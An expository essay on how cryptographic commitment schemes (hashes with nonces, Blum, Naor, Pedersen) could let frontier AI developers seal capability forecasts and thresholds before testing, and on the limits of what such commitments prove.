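# Cryptographic commitments to the dangerous-capability test results of frontier AI models: what they guarantee and what they cannot

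## What a developer would commit to, and what a commitment scheme is

A commitment scheme is a cryptographic procedure that lets someone fix a value now, keep it secret, and prove later that it has not changed. Cryptographers devised it in the early 1980s for problems such as tossing a coin when the two people involved are in different places and do not trust each other. One person calls heads or tails in sealed form, the other tosses the coin and announces the result, and the caller then unseals the call. Neither can cheat, because the person tossing the coin announces the result without knowing the call, and the caller cannot change the call after hearing the result.

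Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) face a similar problem. Before releasing a model, a developer usually runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. It compares the result with a threshold, the level at which it has said it will add stronger safeguards or delay the release. Nearly all of this happens inside the company. Outsiders often learn the result only when the release is announced, and they cannot tell whether the threshold was set or changed after someone had seen the score. A commitment can help settle that question without requiring the developer to reveal the threshold publicly in the meantime.

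### A test of 200 tasks

Suppose a developer has trained a model but not yet released it, and has a cyber test of 200 tasks. In each task, the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text, which a program can check. The score is the share of tasks solved. The developer has set its threshold at 20%, so it can release the model with ordinary safeguards only if the model solves fewer than 40 tasks.

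The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but tests of this kind exist and scores on them rise fast. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, as such tasks are usually called, in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI also made a forecast of sorts, saying it would plan as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level on its scale of cyber risk. That forecast was public and gave no number. A developer that wanted to forecast a specific score and keep it from competitors until release would need another method.

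### Why outsiders want proof, and why a developer may want secrecy

Suppose the model solves 43 of the 200 tasks. A developer that already knows this has many ways to bring the result below the threshold. It could raise the threshold from 20% to 25%. It could discard four of the solved tasks as faulty, which leaves 39 out of 196, just under 20%. It could allow one attempt per task instead of the five it had planned, or report the score of a slightly earlier version of the model. Each of these changes has an innocent explanation, which will sometimes be true.

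Something like this has happened on a small scale. In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a review of the policy's first year and discloses two lapses. The policy had specified placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy, but Anthropic had used different ones. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it answer several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought the replacement tasks were a stronger test, and they may well have been, but an outsider who learns of a substitution afterwards has to take that on trust.

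*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". It says that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings, and that a company can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessors' work even when it lets them in. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examines claims such as "no uplift above threshold" from a red team, a group that deliberately attacks or misuses a model to find its dangers. To check such a claim, an outsider would need the protocol and the reason for the threshold, which developers almost never publish.

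A developer could address much of this by publishing its forecast, threshold and tasks in advance, which would require a reliable date and no secrecy. But developers have real reasons not to publish these. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists a model's expected capability level, and whether it will approach a risk threshold, among the things companies could disclose before training starts. He grants that they may be reluctant to tell the public, because rivals would learn about performance and costs. Publishing the tasks could also be dangerous, since those in a realistic cyber test can come close to instructions for an attack.

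Tests also lose value once their contents are known. A task on the internet can end up in a model's training data, and the model's score may then reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material before, so it built an internal version of the test from 20 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had been disclosed more recently.

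These reasons for secrecy are strong for a list of tasks, fairly strong for a forecast, and weak for a bare threshold. Knowing that the threshold is "40 out of 200" would not help an attacker or show a rival how to build anything. A developer that keeps even that number secret should give a better explanation than commercial sensitivity.

### Four things a developer could fix

The file behind a commitment can contain anything, and it matters a good deal what the developer puts there.

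1. A forecast of the score. Before the test, the developer writes down how many of the 200 tasks it expects the model to solve. When it later reveals the forecast, people can see how well it understands its own models, and hence whether it is likely to have safeguards ready in time.
2. The threshold and what follows from crossing it. The number is of little use without the consequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has consequences of the right kind: OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and at "Critical", the level above, it requires safeguards during development too.
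3. The test plan, meaning the full rule that turns a model into a score: the tasks, the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the grading and the rounding. A fixed threshold with a loose plan constrains very little, because 40 tasks in one attempt each and 40 tasks in ten attempts each describe quite different models.
4. The measured result, after the test and before release. This guards against later editing, for instance after an outside evaluator has reported a different score or after the release has gone badly.

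A developer can commit to a forecast, a threshold and a test plan before anyone has seen a result, but can commit to a measured result only after running the test. Committing to that result is no evidence that the developer set the threshold before seeing the result.

Timing is hard to prove even for the things a developer can commit to before testing. A commitment carries no date, so the developer also needs a timestamp, which is independent evidence that a file existed no later than a certain moment. Outsiders would also need evidence of when testing began, which is harder to get. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, states that risk assessment may go on throughout a model's life, including during development. A developer could therefore try the 200 tasks on a half-trained version, learn a lot about the final score, and still make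 its commitment before the official test.

### The locked box

A commitment scheme is usually pictured as a locked box. In the commit phase, the developer writes "40 tasks" on a slip of paper, locks the slip in a box, gives the box to the public and keeps the key. In the opening phase, it hands over the key and everyone reads the slip. Nobody can read the slip before then, a property cryptographers call hiding. The developer also can't swap the slip, because the public has the box. This second property is called binding, and it means the developer cannot open one commitment to two different values.

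In practice, a short string of characters takes the place of the box. A hash function is a public function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Two different files with the same hash are called a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one is infeasible with a sound hash function.

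A hash alone would bind the developer well enough, but it would do little to hide the score. The test has only 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200, so a rival who guessed the file's layout could hash all 201 versions in well under a second and see which one matched. The developer therefore hashes the file together with a nonce, a long secret random string. The rival would then have to guess the nonce too, and there are far too many possibilities to try.

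The developer writes its file, adds the nonce, computes the hash and publishes the hash as its commitment. Months later, the developer opens the commitment by publishing the file and the nonce, and anyone with a laptop can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the file is the one the developer had when it made the commitment.

Unlike a box, a commitment cannot be forced open. If the developer loses the nonce or declines to publish it, the public cannot recover or check the result from the 64 characters. The public also cannot see from them whether the committed content is true, or even whether it is about AI. A false score passes the check just as well as an accurate one.

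### A commitment is not a promise

The word "commitment" means different things in AI policy and cryptography. Belfield recounts that sixteen companies agreed to "Frontier AI Safety Commitments" at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Those are promises about how a company will behave, which it can keep, break or rewrite. A cryptographic commitment fixes a string and doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates the gap. In earlier versions, the company promised to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that promise with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections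 will set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more forgiving and concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not follow in practice.

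Cryptography has no bearing on that quarrel, because both versions of the policy are public and anyone can compare them. Suppose instead that the developer with the 200 tasks cryptographically commits to the sentence "at 40 or more we delay the release by three months", gets a score of 55, releases on schedule, and then opens the commitment. The scheme has worked perfectly, in that everyone now has proof that the developer broke its own rule, but it did not prevent the release.

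### Who is waiting for the opening

The public mostly wants to know, at release or soon after, whether the developer changed its standard to fit the result, so it can wait for the developer to open the commitment. Rivals want the forecast as early as possible so they can plan their own releases, and developers hide the forecast largely to prevent this. But rivals also have a legitimate interest, because some safety promises work only if competitors can show each other evidence of their safety. Anthropic, for example, promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety posture, with delays if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a convincing case that it has contained catastrophic risk.

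A regulator wants to see the test results before the model is released, while it can still act. The commitment alone does not reveal them at that point, even if the law entitles the regulator to see them. Belfield suggests giving home governments the full details where publication would be too risky or commercially damaging.

Outside evaluators need the test plan early to criticise or repeat the test. Under its current policy, Anthropic would give external reviewers a nearly unredacted risk report and ask for public comments within 30 days, though the policy requires such a review only in certain cases. A commitment could complement such private access. If an evaluator reads the file in March and the developer opens the commitment in June, the evaluator can confirm that the public got the same file.

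### How developers state thresholds in 2026

Real thresholds are seldom as precise as 40 out of 200. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, and the leading ones define their thresholds mainly in words. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had met this threshold. By 1 September it had concluded from benchmarks and expert assessments that Astra had.

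Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests with "pre-determined" numerical levels of performance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The published descriptions of its cyber tiers do not include those levels, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also relies on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. In April, Google DeepMind added a new category, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

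Anthropic's policy differs most from the running example. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The company writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped specifying evaluations in advance, arguing that such evaluations may miss emerging risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often. Since version 3.0 it has reworded individual thresholds three times, in April, May and July.

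The case for flexibility is serious, since a developer that finds a better test in May should not have to rely on a worse one because it wrote that one down in March. Outsiders cannot check how a developer uses this flexibility, but a commitment would not have to remove it. OpenAI's pre-determined performance levels are the closest real counterpart to the 40 tasks, and a developer could seal such levels before testing and open them at release. If the model scored above the sealed level and the developer's experts still judged it to be below the threshold, readers would see both facts and could ask for the reasons.

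## One bit: committing to "above" or "below" the threshold

The developer could commit to as little as a single bit. Before the test, it sets b = 1 if it expects the model to solve at least 40 of the 200 tasks, and b = 0 if it expects fewer. The mathematics for one bit is short enough to give in full, and very little of it changes for longer messages.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined that Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car by tossing a coin over the telephone. Blum's solution needs only arithmetic with remainders. Bob picks two large primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, keeps them secret and sends Alice their product n. Alice picks a random number x and sends Bob the remainder when x² is divided by n.

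That remainder has four square roots. A quantity called the Jacobi symbol, which anyone can compute quickly, is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the symbol of x, the root Alice started from. She then reveals x, and both can check whether he was right.

If n = 77, which is 7 × 11, and Alice sends 4, the square roots of 4 are 2, 9, 68 and 75 (9² is 81, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 77). The symbol is +1 for 9 and 68 and −1 for 2 and 75. Bob knows the primes and can list all four roots, but no amount of computing will tell him which one Alice picked. Alice could cheat if she knew one root of each sign, but she could then use the two roots to factor n. For example, 9 − 2 = 7, which divides 77. Cheating is therefore as hard as factoring n.

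To commit to a bit b, the developer plays Alice and chooses as x a root with symbol +1 if b = 1, or −1 if b = 0. The receiver, who might be a regulator, plays Bob. The receiver could also cheat, by choosing an n for which all four roots have the same symbol, so Blum has Alice test n with 80 random challenges. A bad n has a 1 in 2^80 chance of passing them.

Blum used a 160-digit n and assumed that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor it in five years, so he barred any dispute brought more than five years after n was published. The limit was prudent, because researchers in Bonn factored a 160-digit product of two 80-digit primes in 2003. Alice could use such a method to open her old commitments either way. Even with that method, Bob cannot work out a bit that she never opened.

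### Two games

Cryptographers define hiding ("reveals nothing") and binding ("cannot change") as games against an adversary, because the quoted phrases are too vague to prove anything about. Seurin's textbook chapter *Commitment Schemes* gives these definitions.

In the hiding game, a referee tosses a fair coin to choose b, commits to b using the scheme, and gives the commitment to an adversary, who must guess b. The adversary represents a rival or journalist who sees the published string. A blind guess is right half the time. The adversary's advantage is how far its chance of winning is from one half, and a scheme is hiding if that advantage is negligible.

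In the binding game, the developer is the adversary. It produces a string c by any method, along with one opening of c to 0 and another to 1, and wins if both pass the public check. A scheme is binding if the developer's chance of winning is negligible.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the adversary's computing power. If the advantage is negligible only for adversaries with realistic resources, the property is computational and rests on an assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. If the advantage stays negligible even for an adversary that can try every possibility, the property is unconditional. Damgård and Nielsen (2008), in *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, warn that the usual proofs of computational security describe what happens as keys grow longer. A scheme can have such a proof and still be easy to break at the key length used in practice.

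### A hash of the bit, with and without a nonce

The obvious scheme, publishing the SHA-256 hash of the bit, does not hide it. The hash of the character "0" begins 5feceb66 and the hash of "1" begins 6b86b273. A rival can hash both and see which one matches, so the adversary wins the hiding game every time. Damgård and Nielsen point out that any scheme in which the committer makes no random choice is insecure, whatever function it uses.

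The developer instead picks a nonce r of 256 random bits, publishes c = SHA-256(r followed by b), and later opens the commitment by revealing r and b. The developer would need a SHA-256 collision to win the binding game, and a rival would have to search through 2^256 nonces to win the hiding game by guessing.

This argument proves binding, assuming nobody can find collisions, but its case for hiding is weaker. *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* (Halevi and Micali, 1996) observes that a hash function could resist collisions perfectly and still leak some bits of its input, possibly including b. Nobody knows of such a leak in SHA-256. But to prove hiding, cryptographers have to assume more than collision resistance. They usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new input with a fresh random string.

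Halevi and Micali found a way to avoid the extra assumption. To commit to a single bit b, the developer picks a random string x of about a thousand bits and publishes its hash, a random selection of positions in x, and one correcting bit. Once x is revealed, a reader recovers b by adding the bits in those positions and the correcting bit, then checking whether the total is odd or even. The 256-bit hash is too short to determine a thousand-bit string, so before the opening an enormous number of candidates for x remain, and about half of them give each answer. Even an adversary with unlimited computing power gets only an exponentially small advantage in guessing b. Binding still requires only that collisions be infeasible to find.

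### Naor's scheme

*Bit commitment using pseudorandomness* (Naor, 1991) instead uses a pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no feasible computation can distinguish from a truly random one. In this scheme, the seed has n bits and the output has 3n. The scheme also uses XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

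1. The receiver picks a random string R of 3n bits and sends it to the developer.
2. The developer picks a random seed s of n bits and computes G(s).
3. To commit to 0 it sends G(s). To commit to 1 it sends G(s) XOR R.
4. To open, it reveals s and the bit, and the receiver recomputes the string.

A random string XORed with R is still random, so a rival who could tell the two kinds of answer apart could also tell G's output from random. The commitment therefore hides the bit as long as G is a secure pseudorandom generator.

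Binding needs no assumption. To open the commitment both ways, the developer needs two seeds, s and s′, such that G(s) XOR G(s′) = R. There are 2^n seeds, so there are at most 2^(2n) pairs, and each pair fits exactly one R. The receiver drew R at random from 2^(3n) strings, so the chance that any pair fits is at most 2^(2n) / 2^(3n) = 2^−n. With n = 128, that is less than one in 10^38. Unlimited computing power doesn't improve the developer's chances, because for almost every R no such pair exists.

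The drawback is that the receiver must send the first message, R. A company that commits to the whole public has no single receiver, and it must not choose R itself, since it could pick two seeds first and set R to G(s) XOR G(s′). A regulator could supply R, or the company could take it from a public lottery drawn after everyone has agreed on the rule for deriving R. One R is enough for any number of commitments, because the counting argument covers every pair of seeds.

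### Pedersen's scheme

*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) presents a commitment scheme built for dividing a secret among several people so that each can check their share. It has become one of the most widely used commitment schemes. The scheme works with remainders on division by a large prime p. It uses two public numbers, g and h, from a set of q remainders, where q is a prime that divides p − 1. Every number in the set is a power of g, so h = g^a for some exponent a, which no one is allowed to know. Finding a from g and h is the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible for ordinary computers when the numbers are large.

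To commit to m, which here is the bit, the developer picks a random r between 0 and q − 1 and publishes

C = g^m h^r,

always keeping only the remainder on division by p. To open, it publishes m and r.

A small example shows how this hides the bit. Suppose p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3, and the developer commits to m = 1 with r = 2. Then C = 2 × 9 = 18. But 3^9 also leaves remainder 18 on division by 23, so 18 is equally a commitment to m = 0 with r = 9. For each of the 11 possible values of C, each bit has exactly one r that fits. Since the developer chose r at random, all 11 values are equally likely whichever bit it committed to, and even a rival with unlimited computing power who finds both openings cannot tell which one the developer used. Hiding is therefore perfect, meaning that the rival's advantage is exactly zero.

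Suppose now that a dishonest developer can open C both as (m, r) and as (m′, r′), with m different from m′. Then

g^m h^r = g^m′ h^r′, so g^(m − m′) = h^(r′ − r), and therefore a = (m − m′) / (r′ − r),

with the division carried out modulo q. The two values of r must differ, because otherwise m and m′ would be equal. So anyone who holds two openings of one commitment can calculate the discrete logarithm of h. In the example, a = (1 − 0) / (9 − 2) = 1/7. Modulo 11 this is 8, because 7 × 8 = 56 leaves remainder 1, and indeed 2^8 = 256 leaves remainder 3 on division by 23. With numbers of realistic size, a developer that could cheat could solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be out of reach.

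The commitment does not bind a developer that knows a when it publishes C, because it can later compute an r′ for any m′ it likes, as r′ = r + (m − m′)/a. A developer can arrange this by picking a and setting h = g^a, and its commitments will look the same as anyone else's. Seurin cites the e-voting system of Scytl and Swiss Post as a real case in which someone could have used this trapdoor. Pedersen suggested that a trusted centre choose g and h, or that the participants choose them by a coin-flipping protocol. A common solution today is to derive h by hashing a public phrase into the set, so that nobody could choose the exponent. Anyone who relies on a Pedersen commitment should check how the committer obtained h.

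### Why no scheme has both properties unconditionally

Pedersen's scheme is unconditionally hiding but binding only under an assumption, and Naor's is the reverse. Damgård and Nielsen give a short proof that no ordinary two-party scheme can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding.

Suppose the developer has committed to 0 and published c. If no nonce opens c as 1, a rival with unlimited computing power can learn this by trying every nonce and conclude that the bit is 0, so hiding fails. If some nonce does open c as 1, a developer with unlimited computing power can find it and open c as either bit, so binding fails.

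The argument also covers schemes with several rounds of messages, because each party sees everything the other sends. It still holds if a scheme is allowed a negligible chance of failure.

A plain hash of a nonce and a bit is open to both failures. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, then for about 37% of commitments no 256-bit nonce gives the same hash with the other bit, so a rival with unlimited computing power could work out the committed bit. For the other 63%, a developer with unlimited computing power could open the commitment as either bit. Nobody has that much computing power, so the scheme works well in practice.

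The proof applies only in the two-party setting. Damgård and Nielsen note that both properties can hold unconditionally when many players take part, or when a noisy channel keeps each party from knowing exactly what the other received. Sending quantum particles instead of ordinary messages does not remove the limit.

| Scheme | Holds against unlimited computing power | Rests on an assumption | Setup |
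|---|---|---|---|
| Blum | Hiding | Binding: nobody can factor n | Receiver chooses n |
| Hash of nonce and bit | Neither | Hiding: the hash leaks nothing. Binding: nobody can find collisions | None |
| Halevi and Micali | Hiding | Binding: nobody can find collisions | None |
| Naor | Binding | Hiding: the output of G looks random | Receiver chooses R |
| Pedersen | Hiding | Binding: nobody can compute discrete logarithms | An outsider or a public rule fixes h |

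### Secrets that must last for decades

The property that has to last longer should be the unconditional one. Moran and Naor (2006) make this argument for elections in *Receipt-Free Universally-Verifiable Voting with Everlasting Privacy*. A hard mathematical problem that protects the honesty of the count has to stay hard only until the election is over, but one that protects ballot secrecy has to stay hard forever, because anyone can keep a copy of the encrypted votes until they can decrypt it. Moran and Naor cite the cryptographer Adi Shamir's estimate that existing public-key systems would remain secure for less than thirty years.

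The same reasoning applies to a commitment. Binding matters until the developer opens the commitment, because being able to cheat after publishing the bit and nonce gains it nothing. Hiding matters for as long as the bit must stay secret. If that is decades, hiding should be the unconditional property.

For a forecast that the developer means to open at release a few months later, the choice hardly matters, and a hash with a nonce is the simplest option. The choice matters for commitments that may never be opened. For example, a developer might cancel the model, or commit to a file of attack tasks that it never intends to publish. If a commitment is opened decades later, binding has to last that long as well.

 

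A quantum computer would make the difference between the schemes matter in practice. Shor's algorithm, which runs on such machines, both factors large numbers and computes discrete logarithms. A developer with a quantum computer could therefore open Blum and Pedersen commitments as either "above" or "below", though a rival with one would still learn nothing from them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Broughton, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could compute a discrete logarithm in minutes on the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect most cryptocurrencies. Modern versions of Pedersen's scheme commonly use curves of that size. The trade publication SecurityWeek put the previous estimate at roughly 10 million qubits and said that even the lower figure was beyond existing hardware.

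Shor's algorithm does not apply to hash functions or to typical pseudorandom generators. The best general quantum method for guessing a nonce reduces the work from 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still out of reach. A cautious user of Naor's scheme would choose n = 256 for the same reason. Halevi and Micali's construction looks like the best choice in the table for a secret that has to last, because its hiding is unconditional and its binding does not depend on a problem that quantum computers are known to solve.

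### Longer messages

All of these schemes can be used to commit to more than one bit. With a hash, the developer can replace the bit with "43 out of 200" or a hundred-page test plan. Halevi and Micali's scheme hashes the message first and commits to the short result, so the commitment stays the same size however long the message is. In Pedersen's scheme, m can be any whole number from 0 to q − 1, and q is typically around 2^256, which is more than large enough for a score. Naor's scheme commits to one bit at a time, but the 201 possible scores fit into eight bits, and eight commitments with n = 128 take up 384 bytes.

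The security games barely change when the committed value is a score instead of a bit. In the hiding game, the adversary now names two messages of the same length, the referee commits to one of them at random, and the adversary has to tell which. A scheme that passes this test reveals no more about a score than about a bit, so a score is cryptographically no harder to commit to. The difficulties with numbers come from how people use the scheme, such as leaving out the nonce or disagreeing about rounding.

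### What a correct opening proves

When the developer opens its commitment and the check succeeds, outsiders learn that the developer had fixed the bit by the time it published the commitment. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes how someone can use this to show that a message did not depend on information that came out after the commitment.

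Even that statement needs support from outside the scheme. Establishing "this committer" requires a signature or some other link to the company, and establishing "by the time of publication" requires a timestamp. Blum had Alice and Bob sign their messages for the first reason. Without such a link, a rival could copy the developer's string, post it as its own, wait for the developer to publish the nonce, and claim the same forecast. Naming the company and the model in the committed file prevents this.

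The opening does not prove that the bit is true, that anyone ran the test, or that the developer will add the safeguards its policy calls for. If the developer opens b = 0 ("below the threshold"), the check succeeds whether the model solved 31 tasks or 43. The opening also does not show that this was the developer's only commitment. A company that had published one commitment to 0 and another to 1 could open whichever turned out right.

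### How much one correct bit is worth

Suppose the developer did make a single honest forecast, and an outside evaluator confirms a score that matches it. This is only weak evidence that the developer understands its models, because a blind guess at one bit is right half the time.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the developer is a good forecaster, right 95% of the time, or that it knows nothing and tosses a coin. One correct bit raises the probability of the good forecaster from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%. Five correct bits for five models raise it to 96%. One wrong bit lowers it from 50% to 9%, so a developer has much more to lose from a failed forecast than to gain from a successful one, and some reason to leave the failed ones unopened. If it opens only the forecasts that came true, its record will be perfect whatever it knew, so the reader has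 to count the unopened commitments too.

The evidence is weaker still when most models fall on one side of the threshold. If nine models in ten score above it, a developer that knows nothing can write b = 1 every time and be right 90% of the time. One correct bit then raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 51%, and five in a row raise it only to 57%. This is a realistic worry for a threshold of 20%, because on a test where scores rise as fast as OpenAI's did on capture-the-flag tasks in 2025, "above" soon becomes the safe guess for every new frontier model.

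A correct forecast of the rarer result is stronger evidence that the developer could predict how its model would score. With the same nine-in-ten chance of "above", a developer that wrote b = 0 as a guess would be right only one time in ten. But a "below" result also lets the developer release its model with ordinary safeguards, and because the developer runs the test, it can make that forecast come true by discarding a few solved tasks.

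## The 2007 election prediction with twelve possible openings

On 30 November 2007, the cryptographers Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the result. They said they would keep the prediction secret until after the vote to avoid influencing voters, and published only its MD5 hash, 3D515DEAD7AA16560ABA3E9DF05CBC80. MD5 is an older hash function with a 128-bit output that many people still used at the time. Further down the same page, they admitted that they had cheated by preparing twelve PDF documents with that same hash, each naming a different winner.

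Anyone could download ten of the twelve documents. These named politicians such as John McCain, Mitt Romney and Al Gore, and also Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. The group kept the other two documents back as a puzzle, though readers could easily notice that the ten left out Hillary Clinton and Rudy Giuliani, who were then leading their parties' polls. One of the ten named Barack Obama, so a year later the group had a document that named the right winner and matched a hash published long before the vote, which is enough to pass the usual check of an opening.

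### How twelve files came to share a hash

MD5 reads a file in 64-byte blocks and updates a 128-bit state with each one. The state after the last block is the hash. If two files reach the same state at the same point and are identical from there on, they have the same hash.

The group used a method called a chosen-prefix collision, which can give two files the same hash whatever their beginnings. A long search finds data to add to each file so that the hash function's internal states differ only in certain ways, and a few more blocks of data then cancel the remaining differences. The group put this random-looking data into an image that each PDF contains but never displays.

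One collision joins two files, so joining twelve takes eleven collisions, arranged like a knockout tournament. The group first joined eight documents, then added four more after the announcement of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, which Gore shared. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and one quad-core PC, so all eleven took about three weeks at most. Stevens says in *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* (2007), a news item from CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, that a normal PC would have taken about 30 times longer.

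A reader who opened one of the files would have found only one candidate's name in it, even when inspecting it bit by bit. Stevens's thesis, *Attacks on hash functions and applications* (2012), presents a way to recognise such a collision from a single file, but the reader has to suspect one first. A digital signature would not have helped either, because the usual methods sign the hash and not the file itself. The group's signature on one document was therefore valid for all twelve.

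### Why binding rests on collision resistance

The group wrote all the documents first and then published whatever hash they ended up sharing, so it did not have to invert MD5, that is, find a file that produces a given hash. Nobody had found a practical way to do that. If the group had written only a document naming John Edwards, published its hash, and looked for a matching Obama document after the election, it would have needed about 2^128 attempts.

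Every committer has this freedom. The developer with the 200 tasks writes both the "above" file and the "below" file, chooses each nonce, and publishes nothing until it is satisfied. Binding therefore requires collision resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find any collision. A rival lacks the committer's freedom, so it cannot produce a second file that matches an honest developer's MD5 commitment. Neither can a developer that committed honestly and later changed its mind.

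With enough computation, a developer can find an "above" file and a "below" file with the same hash, even if the hash function is flawless. Suppose the hash is n bits long, and the developer writes 2^(n/2) versions of each file, each with a different nonce. That makes 2^(n/2) × 2^(n/2) = 2^n pairs. Each pair matches with probability 2^−n, so the developer can expect about one match. This takes on the order of 2^(n/2) hashes, far fewer than the 2^n needed to match a fixed hash. Counting pairs also explains why two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

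For MD5, a generic collision search takes about 2^64 hash computations. *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2012) describes an attack that exploits the function's flaws to reduce this to about 2^39, or about a day on one quad-core PC. For SHA-256 and the 256-bit version of SHA-3, the generic search takes about 2^128 computations, which is infeasible. A developer loses that protection if it shortens the hash. If it publishes only the first 16 of a SHA-256 hash's 64 characters, only 64 bits remain, and a laptop could find a matching "above" and "below" within a day.

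### How sound SHA-256 and SHA-3 are today

SHA-256 mixes each block of a file in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure its safety by attacking versions with fewer steps. The collision record stood at 31 steps for more than a decade, then rose quickly in 2026. In June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 38 steps with an attack of complexity 2^104.3. In November, *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) described a 39-step attack that would have a complexity of about 2^98.7 and need only a megabyte of memory. Nobody has run that attack in full. Actual collisions have been produced for at most 36 steps, and Porechna and colleagues judge that the full function still has a substantial margin.

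SHA-3 has a quite different design, with 24 rounds of mixing. Yan, Bao and Li (2026) study collision attacks on a five-round version in *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks*.

AI models have started to contribute to this kind of research. *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company MiniMax found collisions in Waterfall-256, a losing candidate in the competition that chose SHA-3, in 0.045 seconds on one processor core. The cryptographer JP Aumasson doubts that such models will threaten the main standards. His *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) discusses an attack that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, a standard cipher. He considers it more significant that the model found no attack on the full ten rounds.

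SHA-256 and SHA3-256 both look safe if the developer will open its forecast within a year. For extra protection, the developer can publish both hashes of the same file and nonce. To cheat, it would then need two different files whose hashes match under both functions.

### Herding a prediction to a published hash

Stevens and his co-authors could open only the predictions they had prepared, and they accepted a small risk that someone else would win. Kelsey and Kohno (2005), in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*, had already shown that a committer with enough computing power does not need to prepare a list of predictions. They imagine a Nostradamus who advertises an MD5 hash in the *New York Times* early in 2006 and claims that it covers the year's closing prices for every share in the S&P 500. After the year ends, he publishes a file that matches the advertised hash and contains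 the exact prices followed by rambling prophecies.

1. Before placing the advertisement, Nostradamus starts from 2^k different states and finds blocks that merge them in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, until one state is left. He publishes the hash that this state leads to.
2. When he knows the prices, he writes them at the start of a file and tries one block after another until the running state equals one of his 2^k starting states. This takes about 2^(n−k) attempts.
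3. He then adds the blocks that lead from that state to the final one. The prophecies are there to disguise them.

A larger k makes the first stage longer and the second shorter. For a brute-force attack on a 128-bit hash, Kelsey and Kohno find that the total work is lowest at k = 41, at about 2^87 steps. For SHA-256, the minimum is about 2^172 steps. A single collision takes far fewer, about 2^128, so a developer able to herd SHA-256 could cheat with less work by preparing two files with the same hash.

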